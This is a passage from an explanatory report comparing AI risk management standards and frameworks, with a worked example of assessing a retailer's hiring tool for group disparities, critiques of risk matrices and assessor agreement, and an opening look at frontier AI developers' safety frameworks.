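Each document makes the decision a little more orderly, and none supplies the number. Some researchers want to put more calculation into the process. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, point out that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 do not infer risk from how a system behaves. They define risk as expected harm:

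R = Σ L(ω) p(ω)

Here p(ω) is the probability of an outcome ω and L(ω) is the harm it does. Banerjee and Raju's statistical model uses observations of a system in use to keep re-estimating how much the system's data, hardware and model contribute to the risk, which should stay within a set budget. But as they acknowledge, someone still has to specify the harm function and the budget. That means deciding how bad each harm is and how much risk to accept, which the standards also leave open.

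### Assessing the impact on people

ISO/IEC 42005 starts from the people a system affects, so it suits cases like hiring, where most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how to set up an impact assessment process and what to record. The record covers the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and model, the place and languages of use, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and foreseeable misuse. The British Standards Institution's page for the published version, *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (BSI, 2025), also lists a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. A small organisation could start from the template almost immediately.

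The advice on timing is particularly good. ISO/IEC recommends considering a reassessment when the intended use, the data, the system's performance or the law changes, and finishing any reassessment before making the change. If the employer also wanted to use its hiring tool for promotions, that would be a new use, and the reassessment should come first.

ISO/IEC also describes a triage stage, in which a shorter assessment determines whether a system is high-risk and needs a full one. Each organisation defines "high-risk" for itself, so an employer could define it narrowly enough to exempt its hiring tool from a full assessment. That would be hard to defend, because the draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, and losing a chance at a job seems to qualify.

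### What a crosswalk shows

NIST publishes crosswalks from its framework to several of these standards. They help readers find the relevant clause, but they are easy to misread as evidence that an organisation that meets one document also meets the other. Matched items cover a similar subject but may not be equally strict. The first three rows below come from NIST's table for ISO/IEC 42001, and the last from its *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*.

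| NIST item | Matching clauses | What they share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerance | 42001, clause 6.1.1 | How much risk is acceptable | ISO/IEC also requires criteria that can separate acceptable from unacceptable risks |
| Measure 2.6: demonstrate that the system is safe and its residual risk is within tolerance | 42001, clause 8.2 and guidance on testing, monitoring and event logs | Checking the system before and during use | NIST sets a condition on the result, while the matching items concern activities |
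| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | 42001, guidance on assessing impacts on individuals and on society | Effects on people | An organisation can describe impacts without calculating a fairness metric |
| Measure 1: identify and apply appropriate methods and metrics | 42005, none | Nothing | No counterpart |

Either document can be the stricter one. ISO/IEC 42001 is firmer than NIST on criteria, but its only matches for fairness are in Annex B, which gives guidance on controls. Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation to consider that guidance, but not to follow it. So a company can meet ISO/IEC 42001 without ever having compared the shortlisting rates of men and women, even though the crosswalk shows a match for NIST's Measure 2.11.

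For ISO/IEC 42005, NIST found no counterpart to eight of the framework's 19 categories. They include all four under Manage, the two on third-party software and data under Govern and Map, and Measure 1. The gap at Measure 1 matters most, because an assessor who turns to ISO/IEC 42005 for help in choosing a metric will apparently find none. But a blank row doesn't prove that the standard omits the topic. NIST left the row blank for Manage 2, which covers plans to increase benefits and reduce harm, yet the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 has a clause called "Measures to address harms and benefits". NIST may have worked from an earlier draft or read the clause narrowly.

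The tables also differ in how specific their matches are. NIST compares ISO/IEC 42001 with individual subcategories, ISO/IEC 42005 with whole categories, and ISO/IEC 23894 with entire functions. A match to the whole Measure function, which has 22 subcategories, means very little for any one of them. The tables also contain small mistakes. NIST labels clause 6.1.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 "Objective" in one row and "General" in others, and it worked from the final draft of that standard rather than the published text. Anyone relying on a match should read both passages in their current editions.

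### Attempts to merge the schemes

Several people have tried to go beyond crosswalks and merge multiple documents into one scheme. Dhiman combines ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act into a taxonomy with eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight and robustness. Each control links to the clause, subcategory or article it came from and to the evidence for it. An organisation would then keep one inventory of systems and one set of records for all three. Dhiman also cites an earlier scheme, UGAF-ITS, which reduces the same three documents to twelve controls for intelligent transport systems.

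Dhiman acknowledges where merging the three documents fails. The AI Act is binding and applies to particular systems and the companies that supply or use them, NIST's voluntary framework covers the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation. They also use different criteria for what makes a system risky. The Act lists high-risk uses in advance, including uses in employment, so a hiring tool can be legally high-risk even when the employer's own measurements suggest that little risk remains. Dhiman's solution is to record every verdict separately and never average them, which seems right because a good test result does not cancel a legal duty.

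The likely benefit of merging is less duplicated paperwork, though this is unproven. Dhiman has illustrated the taxonomy with two worked examples but has not yet tried it on a portfolio of real systems. Merging also does not settle which methods to use. The taxonomy's domain for risk and impact assessment combines Article 9 of the Act, NIST's Map and Measure functions, and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, all of which mostly describe a process and leave the choice of metric and limit open.

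### How to choose

The purpose of the assessment is a sensible starting point, because a law or contract may determine which standards to use. The organisation's role comes next, then its size and sector. Most organisations will fit several rows of the table and can combine them.

| Situation | Where to start | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal decision on whether to use a system | ISO 31000 and 23894, with a technique from IEC 31010 | Flexible, and needs no new management system | Nobody outside checks the result |
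| Assurance for customers | ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside body can certify it | Certification concerns the organisation, and customers may care more about the product |
| Legal defence | The document the law names, in the edition it names | A court or regulator has a reason to take it into account | The law may change |
| Developer | ISO/IEC 23894 | Lists AI risk sources and links risk management to the system's life cycle | Testing needs other standards |
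| Deployer | ISO/IEC 42005 | Covers the setting and the people affected | Needs ISO/IEC 23894 or similar for treating the risks |
| Buyer | The supplier controls in ISO/IEC 42001 | Cover suppliers and the division of responsibilities | The supplier may not share its evidence |
| Small organisation | The ISO/IEC 42005 template and Australia's Foundations | Quick to start | Easy to fill in without much thought |
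| Large organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | Shares its structure with standards the organisation may already use for quality and information security | Heavy if it has only one or two AI systems |
| Regulated sector | The sector's own framework | Reflects what its regulators expect | May not cover every AI risk |

Choosing a standard for legal defence requires the most care. Colorado's original AI law recognised the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which a company could use to defeat a claim. According to Dhiman, Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A company that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for this defence would now have to check what the new law offers. In the EU, certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a system complies with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards will give a presumption of compliance.

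NIST matches third-party risks to the ISO/IEC 42001 controls on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities, but the same entries are blank in the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42005. A buyer that used ISO/IEC 42005 alone could carefully assess harm to applicants and still have no agreement on who fixes the tool if it goes wrong.

An organisation's size affects how much formal process it needs more than what it should find out about its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size, but it requires internal audits, management reviews and an AI policy from top management. A firm of ten people with one chatbot would put most of that effort into running the management system and little into examining the chatbot. A bank that already works to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI.

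Sector frameworks are worth looking for before general standards. TechTarget's *Compare AI risk management frameworks from NIST and beyond* describes one that the Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, wrote for banks, insurers and other financial companies. It follows US financial regulations and maps closely to the NIST framework, so a bank that uses it need not start again if a customer asks about NIST. Sectors can differ in what they mean by risk. In safety work, "risk" often covers only harm, whereas ISO 31000 also includes good outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to adopt its sector's definition. The organisation should do so before assessing anything, or its engineers and managers may be rating different things.

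A company with 150 staff might want to buy a hiring tool and have no customers asking for a certificate. It could use the ISO/IEC 42005 template to assess the effects on applicants, ISO/IEC 23894 to organise the risk assessment, and one or two techniques from IEC 31010 to trace how the tool might go wrong. It would ask the supplier for test results and agree in the contract who corrects faults. Subject to employment law, it would also have to set its own limit on the difference in shortlisting rates between groups of applicants. It should set this limit before seeing the results, so that it is less tempted to choose one the tool already meets.

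## Carrying out an assessment: a worked example

Suppose a retailer receives 20,000 job applications a year and plans to use an AI tool to choose the applicants its recruiters will interview. Of the 20,000 applicants, 16,000 belong to group A and 4,000 to group B, an ethnic minority. The retailer follows the US and Australian frameworks and turns to the ISO and IEC standards for detail. A real assessor would face the same decisions and could use the same calculations.

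| Step | What the frameworks ask for | What the standards add | What the assessor still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A reasonable risk tolerance; in Australia, criteria that include harm to the people affected | ISO/IEC 42001 requires criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | The measure, the limit and who has a say in them |
| Identification | In Australia, consultation about benefits and harms | ISO/IEC 23894 lists risk sources; ISO/IEC 42005 has a template | Which groups and harms to examine |
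| Analysis | An evaluation of fairness, with documented results | ISO/IEC 42001 requires results that allow comparison over time; IEC 31010 describes techniques | The metric, the size of the test and the margin of error |
| Evaluation | A comparison of each risk with the criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 requires a ranking for treatment | The scoring scale and where "high" begins |
| Treatment | A treatment plan, then a reassessment | ISO/IEC 42001 requires managers to approve the residual risk | What to change, and how much proof of improvement is enough |
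| Review | In Australia, criteria for reassessment | ISO/IEC 42005 advises reassessing before a change | The triggers |

### Setting the limit

The retailer begins by deciding how large a difference between the groups it will accept. NIST writes that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should follow any limits in regulations, professional rules or sector guidelines, and otherwise define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the limit to the retailer.

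The main argument for this freedom is that the right limit depends on context. A shop that rejects a good applicant for a till job does less damage than a medical school that rejects a good applicant, because the shop's applicant can apply again next month, while the medical school offers places only once a year. NIST adds that organisations differ in their priorities and resources, and that tolerances change as policies and norms do. People also disagree about what fairness requires, and the retailer knows things a framework writer can't, such as how many of its interviewees it hires.

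The main objection is that the organisation that gains from the tool sets the limit for the people who bear the harm. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each application, the tool saves the retailer almost 1,700 hours a year. Its mistakes mostly harm rejected applicants, who have no say in the limit and may never learn that software rejected them. Market pressure does little to correct this, because a retailer that overlooks good applicants from group B can fill its vacancies from group A and notice nothing.

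The frameworks somewhat limit what the retailer can do. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for criteria that cover harm to applicants, and NIST says development and deployment should stop when risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring. But the retailer still decides which harms are severe, and consulting applicants does not give them a veto.

For hiring tools, the objection seems stronger than the case for freedom. If no outsider sets a minimum, the retailer can write down its reasons for the limit and, before the test, ask people outside the project, including some from group B, to challenge them.

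The retailer also needs something to compare the tool with. NIST says that managing the risks of a system that replaces human work requires some baseline for that work, though it admits that baselines are difficult to set up systematically. The retailer checks last year's records and finds that its recruiters shortlisted 30% of group A and 25% of group B. It decides that the tool must do no worse, so the gap in shortlisting rates must be at most 5 percentage points. It will accept the tool only if the whole margin of error lies within that limit.

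The recruiters may have been biased too, so the retailer should not present the five-point limit as fair. It is the most the retailer will tolerate at the start. The retailer dates the criterion and has a named manager sign it before ordering the test.

### Finding out what could go wrong

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to ask stakeholders about benefits and harms, including effects on vulnerable groups, discriminatory outputs and the use of personal information. Rejected applicants are hard to reach, so the retailer interviews staff from group B, a local employment charity and some people who applied last year. They raise several problems:

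- The tool may rate applicants from group B lower because it learned from the records of past staff.
- Applicants with disabilities may do badly on its timed questions.
- Nobody may be able to explain a rejection or correct a mistake.
- Recruiters may stop reading applications carefully once the tool has ranked them.

They also mention a benefit, which is that applicants would hear back sooner.

For each problem, the retailer tries to work out how the harm would happen. Most of its past staff lived near its older shops, in districts where few members of group B live. If the tool uses home postcodes, it could favour applicants from those districts even without any information about ethnicity. The retailer can therefore ask the supplier whether the tool uses postcodes, and removing them might be a remedy if the test goes badly.

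The retailer also has to decide how to word each risk. "The tool rejects suitable applicants from group B" will probably happen many times a year. "A court finds that the tool discriminates" is much less likely but more expensive for the retailer. Both arise from the same fault, and an assessor who records only the second may give it a low likelihood and move on. The retailer should record them separately, because a treatment that reduces one may not reduce the other.

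The remaining steps follow only the risk to group B. A full assessment would take every item on the list through them.

### Measuring the gap

The retailer tests the tool on 400 applicants from each group. The tool shortlists 120 people from group A (30%) and 84 from group B (21%). The gap is 9 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

At these rates, the tool would shortlist 840 of the year's 4,000 applicants from group B. At group A's rate it would shortlist 1,200, so 360 fewer people from group B reach an interview. If the retailer hires one in ten of the people it interviews, group B loses about 36 jobs a year. A manager can judge the result more easily as a number of people than as a ratio of 0.70.

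A different 800 applicants would have produced slightly different rates. The usual formula for the margin of error, at the 95% level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

Here p is the shortlisting rate in a group and n is the number of people tested in it. With shortlisting rates of 30% and 21% and 400 people in each group, the margin is 0.060, or 6 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly be from 3 to 15 points, which means 120 to 600 people a year.

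The tool fails the retailer's criterion because most of that range lies above 5 points. It would have passed if the retailer had chosen to fail it only when a test *proved* a gap of more than 5 points, because the range starts at 3. Under that wording, an employer could pass almost any tool by testing it on very few people. The choice of who has to prove what can matter as much as the threshold, and neither the frameworks nor the standards settle it.

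The test has other limits. NIST warns that risks measured in a controlled setting may differ from those that emerge in real use, and that a supplier's metrics may not match those of the organisation using the system. If the supplier had tested the tool on applicants for office jobs, the retailer could learn little from its figures about shop work. The retailer also compared shortlisting rates, which don't measure whether the tool picks good employees. It should check that separately, for example by having recruiters grade some applications without seeing the tool's decisions.

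### The four-fifths rule and its legal status

The best-known outside benchmark for such a ratio is the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below this 0.80 threshold.

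The rule has exceptions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. For example, if an employer shortlists three of ten people from one group and two of ten from another, the ratio is 0.67 but the difference is one person. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The agencies look first at the whole selection process. If the retailer's interviews raised group B's hiring rate above four-fifths of group A's, the agencies would not usually examine the tool on its own.

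With 400 people in each group, the ratio also has a margin of error, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.89. The retailer can be fairly confident that the tool shortlists group B less often, but not that the ratio is below 0.8.

The legal status of the rule is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines were "still in effect today" but unconstitutional. Title VII is the federal law against employment discrimination, and disparate impact means a disproportionate effect on one group, whether or not the employer intended it. The office objected that the Guidelines push employers to take race into account by making them liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance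 Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind its copy of the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though such dates often slip. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC has said that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, and a parallel copy, eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the public contracts regulations in June 2026. Anyone relying on the rule should check for a final notice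 first.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decision about whether to keep testing. The EEOC has also withdrawn May 2023 guidance that encouraged employers to assess AI tools for adverse impact, according to the law firm Seyfarth in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But Title VII's disparate impact provisions remain, as do state laws, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of *intentional* discrimination. An employer that stops testing would still be exposed to claims and would know less about its own tool.

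The National Law Review recommends doing the analysis under attorney-client privilege, because a candid self-assessment can otherwise be used as evidence in court. This conflicts with the Australian guidance that organisations should communicate their assessments to stakeholders. A US retailer that wants to follow both will need to decide early which findings to publish and which to share only with its lawyers.

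### Scoring the risk

The retailer has measured this risk, but its board wants to see all the company's risks on one page. Companies often use a risk matrix for this. The assessor scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity, and many companies multiply the two. The retailer's assessor gives the hiring tool 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, for a score of 12. If the company counts scores of 10 and above as "high", the risk goes to the board, but with a cutoff of 15, the same risk stays with a department manager.

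Risk matrices keep workshops focused and direct managers' attention to the highest-priority risks, according to Talbot (2018), a practitioner who also sets out their faults. They are also common because standards promoted them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) names a US military standard and AS/NZS 4360, an Australian and New Zealand forerunner of ISO 31000, among the documents that led organisations to adopt matrices. He found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions, so a method's popularity in standards is weak evidence that it works.

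Cox's central criticism, as Talbot summarises it, is that matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The retailer's risk register shows why. Suppose one likelihood band covers 5–20%, and the severity bands cover losses of $1–10 million and $10–100 million.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Severity band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
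| Data breach | 6% | $11 million | $10–100 million | $0.66 million |
| Discrimination claims over the tool | 19% | $9 million | $1–10 million | $1.71 million |

The data breach and the claims are in the same likelihood band, but the breach is in the higher severity band, so the matrix ranks it first even though its expected loss is less than half that of the claims. A company might sensibly give extra weight to a disaster that could ruin it, but the difference between $9 million and $11 million is too small to justify reversing the order. The reversal happens because the matrix discards differences within a band and exaggerates a small difference across a boundary.

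Risks in the same cell can also differ greatly. A 5% chance of losing $1 million and a 20% chance of losing $10 million fall at the edges of the same cell, but the expected loss is $50,000 for the first and $2 million for the second, which is 40 times as large. Cox calls this range compression.

Multiplying the scores causes another problem, because a score of 4 means only "more than 3", not "twice as much as 2". Suppose a second risk scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Its total is 10, which ranks it below the hiring tool's 12. If each step up in severity doubles the harm, however, severity scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would be fairer. The hiring tool would then score 4 × 4 = 16 and the second risk 2 × 16 = 32, reversing their order. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, found the same fault in guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the scores made one combination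 look twice as risky as another.

The design of the grid also affects how well readers understand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online randomised experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text for presenting risks. When the scales were nonlinear, like the retailer's tenfold loss bands, labels that rose in the same way helped people understand the grid.

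The retailer has to be especially careful about using a matrix to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Wilkinson and David (2009), in *Back to Basics*, argue that matrices are for ranking risks against each other, not for judging whether a single risk is tolerable, though some sectors use them for that. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing them with numerical ranges and probability distributions. This is good advice where data exist, as they do for the gap in shortlisting rates, but the probabilities for a risk such as reputational damage might be little better than guesses. The retailer could keep the matrix as a summary for the board, print the range of 120 to 600 people beside the score, and base its decision on the criterion of 5 points.

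### How far assessors agree

A second assessor might not have given the tool 4 and 3. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) have similar scales but are calculated differently, so comparisons between studies are only rough.

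Agreement can be very poor even among experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental health prompts on eight factors. The psychiatrists used the same calibrated rubric, but the ICC was 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers typically treat as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong judgement could do the most damage. Interviews suggested that they had different views of good care. One put safety first, for instance, while another gave more weight to keeping the person engaged. Averaging their scores would have hidden this disagreement.

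Better agreement is possible, even in the same field. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated chatbot conversations on five dimensions, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement was 0.77. The two studies used different rubrics and materials, so it is hard to be sure why their results differ so much.

Other recent studies suggest that agreement between raters depends heavily on the type of question. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used AI models as raters. Their agreement (alpha) was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four categories that they could recognise from specific wording, such as a statement about dosage, but fell to 0.31 and 0.19 for two categories that required clinical judgement. People also agree fairly well about what a document contains. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social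 Impacts?* (2025), volunteers coded what AI evaluation reports covered, and pairs of them gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases (85.4%). An outsider can therefore check more reliably whether the retailer documented its test than whether it judged the risk correctly.

An assessment also depends on the evidence available. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly in 60% of cases and to within one level in 96.7%, with a weighted kappa of 0.58 or 0.73 depending on how heavily the formula penalised larger disagreements. Most disagreements were about controls that the assessors could read about in the documentation but could not inspect directly.

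Multiplying the scores magnifies a one-level difference between assessors. If the second assessor scores the hiring tool one level lower on both axes, the total falls from 12 to 3 × 2 = 6, well below the line of 10. If they score it one level higher on both, the total rises to 5 × 4 = 20, well above the line of 15.

One remedy is to ask assessors for smaller judgements and calculate the rating from them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security study of a payment protocol for AI agents, had eight participants answer 21 detailed questions about each threat, then calculated severity bands from their answers. The bands matched in 92.3% of pairwise comparisons. That figure is not adjusted for chance agreement, which can matter a lot. If 90% of all ratings were "high", two people guessing at that rate would agree 82% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the ratings are correct, because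 people who use the same flawed formula will still agree.

Clear definitions also make an assessment easier. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 practitioners at a large company who used an online tool to classify AI systems under the EU's AI Act. They had trouble interpreting the legal definitions, but explanations and practical examples helped.

The retailer can apply these findings with little extra work. It replaces "How severe is the harm?" with questions about how many people the tool affects, whether they can appeal and how soon someone would notice a mistake. Two assessors answer separately before discussing the case, and the retailer records both sets of answers. If they still disagree about how bad it is to lose a chance at a job, a manager should settle the point openly, since it is a question of values.

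### Treating the risk

The retailer has the four usual options. It could avoid the risk by not using the tool. It could share the risk by making the supplier pay for any legal claims, but this would protect only the retailer's money, and group B would lose as many interviews as before. It cannot accept the risk, because the tool has failed its criterion. It chooses to reduce the risk, and asks the supplier whether the tool uses postcodes. The supplier confirms that it does. The retailer finds that postcodes do not help predict which shop staff perform well, so the supplier removes them.

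In the United States, the reason for the change matters legally. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different racial groups, so the retailer cannot lower the cut-off for group B. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites the example of New Haven, which lost in the Supreme Court after discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better (*Ricci v. DeStefano*, 2009). Removing a factor that does not predict performance is easier to defend, because it improves the tool regardless of its effect on the ratio. The retailer should record that reason and take legal advice before making the change.

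It then tests the new version on another 400 people from each group. The tool shortlists 30% of group A and 27% of group B, so the measured gap has fallen to 3 points, the ratio has risen to 0.90 and the yearly shortfall has dropped from 360 people to 120. However, the margin of error is still about 6 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 3 points in favour of group B to 9 points against it, and may not have changed.

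The retailer can calculate how large a test it needs. For a margin of 2 points with equal groups:

n = 1.96² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.02² ≈ 3,900 people per group

With a gap of 3 points, that margin gives a range of 1 to 5, which just meets the criterion. But 3,900 is almost all of group B's applicants in a year. Because group A is larger, the retailer can test more people from group A and fewer from group B. Testing about 2,400 people from group B and 9,600 from group A gives the same margin, and the retailer receives that many applications in just over seven months.

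The retailer could run the tool in the background for those seven months while recruiters continue to make the decisions. This would gather the evidence without exposing applicants to the risk, but it would delay the savings. Testing on old applications would be faster if the retailer has the right to reuse them, though the supplier may have trained the tool on similar records, which would inflate the results. Running both versions on the same applicants would also help by showing directly whose results changed. Many employers would skip these steps and start using the tool after the second small test. They would be accepting a possible shortfall of up to 370 people a year, and should say so in the record.

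If the larger test confirms the gap of 3 points, the residual risk is about 120 missed interviews and 12 missed jobs a year for group B. That is fewer than under the recruiters, when the gap was 5 points and group B missed 200 interviews. Managers can reasonably accept this risk, but the ratio of 0.90 does not make the gap legally safe. Over a full year of applications, the margin of error shrinks to about 1.5 points, so a gap of 3 points would be statistically significant. Under the Guidelines, it could count as adverse impact if an agency also considered it significant in practice.

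The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for a response plan in case a residual risk materialises, and for a way for people to challenge decisions. The retailer tells applicants that it uses the tool, lets them ask for a recruiter to review a rejection, and names someone who can switch the tool off.

### The record and the triggers for reassessment

A useful record lets someone who was not involved reconstruct the decision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a good model. Its report card lists the date, the team, the system's name and version, the assessors' level of access and their assumptions. A separate log lists every risk scenario and the reasons for its scores. The retailer adds its criteria and the date it set them, the editions of the standards it used, the raw counts from each test, the views of the people it consulted, and the name of the manager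 who accepted the residual risk.

The raw counts need particular care because, under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has not kept the required data and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest. The National Law Review advises employers to keep these records even if the EEOC drops the requirement, because they may need them to defend a claim.

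Under the advice on timing in ISO/IEC 42005, there would be reason to consider a reassessment if the supplier released a new version, the tool were used for other jobs, or the four-fifths rule were withdrawn. Opening a shop in a different area could be another reason, because it could change the mix of applicants. Several complaints about the same problem should also prompt a review.

It also needs a numerical trigger, since a gap can widen without an obvious cause. Each quarter brings about 1,000 applicants from group B and 4,000 from group A, which gives the measured gap a margin of error of about 3 points. Suppose the retailer investigates whenever the quarterly gap exceeds 5 points. If the true gap is still 3 points, chance will set off a false alarm in about one quarter in ten. If the true gap returns to 9 points, the measured gap will almost certainly exceed the trigger in the first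 quarter. This threshold seems reasonable because an unnecessary investigation takes only some staff time, while a missed problem could mean 90 fewer interviews for group B every three months.

### Common errors and their signs

Several of these errors would leave the paperwork looking complete, so a reviewer should compare the documents with each other as well as read each one.

| Error | Sign in the record |
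|---|---|
| Choosing the limit after the test | The criteria have no date, or a later date than the results |
| Counting only the organisation's losses | Every consequence is a fine, a cost or bad publicity |
| Ignoring the margin of error | The report gives a ratio but not the number of people tested |
| Treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" | A small test leads to the conclusion that the tool is fair |
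| Changing the metric between assessments | Last year's measure is missing and nobody explains why |
| Treating scores as quantities | A fall from 12 to 6 appears as "risk halved" |
| Lowering a score without new evidence | The score drops on the day someone adds a control |
| Counting a transfer of cost as a reduction of harm | Insurance or a contract clause is the only treatment for harm to applicants |
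| Relying on the supplier's test | The version or the type of job differs from the one in use |
| Forgetting the existing process | The record has no figures for human recruiters |
| Reviewing by calendar only | The supplier has updated the tool since the last assessment |

Lowering a score without new evidence is an easy mistake to make, because people routinely use matrices this way. In *Risk matrices*, Pickering lists re-scoring a risk to show that a control works as one of the common uses of matrices. The retailer's assessor could have cut the likelihood from 4 to 2 as soon as the supplier removed the postcodes, before anyone had tested the new version. That would have reduced the total from 12 to 6 and taken the risk off the board's list.

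## Frontier AI developers' frameworks and the standards behind them

The retailer could measure its risk by running the tool on 800 applicants and counting how many it shortlisted from each group. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to consider events that have never happened, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon that kills thousands of people. Since there are no cases to count, they test whether a model has abilities that would make such an event more likely, and decide in advance what to do if it has them.

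The ISO and IEC standards give frontier AI developers limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. A retailer using a narrow hiring tool could list who would use it and how it might go wrong. This is harder for a general-purpose model, which can answer chemistry questions, write software and operate other programs, and whose abilities depend partly on the instructions and tools people give it. Many of the techniques in IEC 31010 assume a more predictable system.

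Frontier AI developers have written their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve of them, from companies including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

### How a frontier framework works

Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluation organisation METR, lists other shared features, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight.

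The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 with version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, still has thresholds and a Responsible Scaling Officer but weakens the company's commitment to pause.

| Part | OpenAI | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that does AI research |
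| Capability thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels in each domain | Thresholds that each call for a higher AI Safety Level |
| Evaluations | Results go into a Capabilities Report | At fixed intervals and after set increases in computing power |
| Safeguards | A Safeguards Report sets out how the company will reduce the risk | Security and deployment measures for each level |
| Release decision | Leadership decides, usually after advice from a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide; the board and a separate trust receive the reports |

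A new OpenAI model reaches the High level for biology if, roughly, it could give people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. To test for this, evaluators might ask the model to plan laboratory work or explain why an experiment failed. They often use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation.

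If the model reaches the High level, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too.

The word "meaningful" is the weak point. A model might answer 80% of the laboratory questions correctly, but there is no agreed way to convert that score into how much the model would help a real attacker. The closest equivalent to the retailer's test is a human uplift trial, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with the model and others without it. Such trials are slow and expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, none of the nine companies it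 covers had run such a trial on the flagship model it examined.

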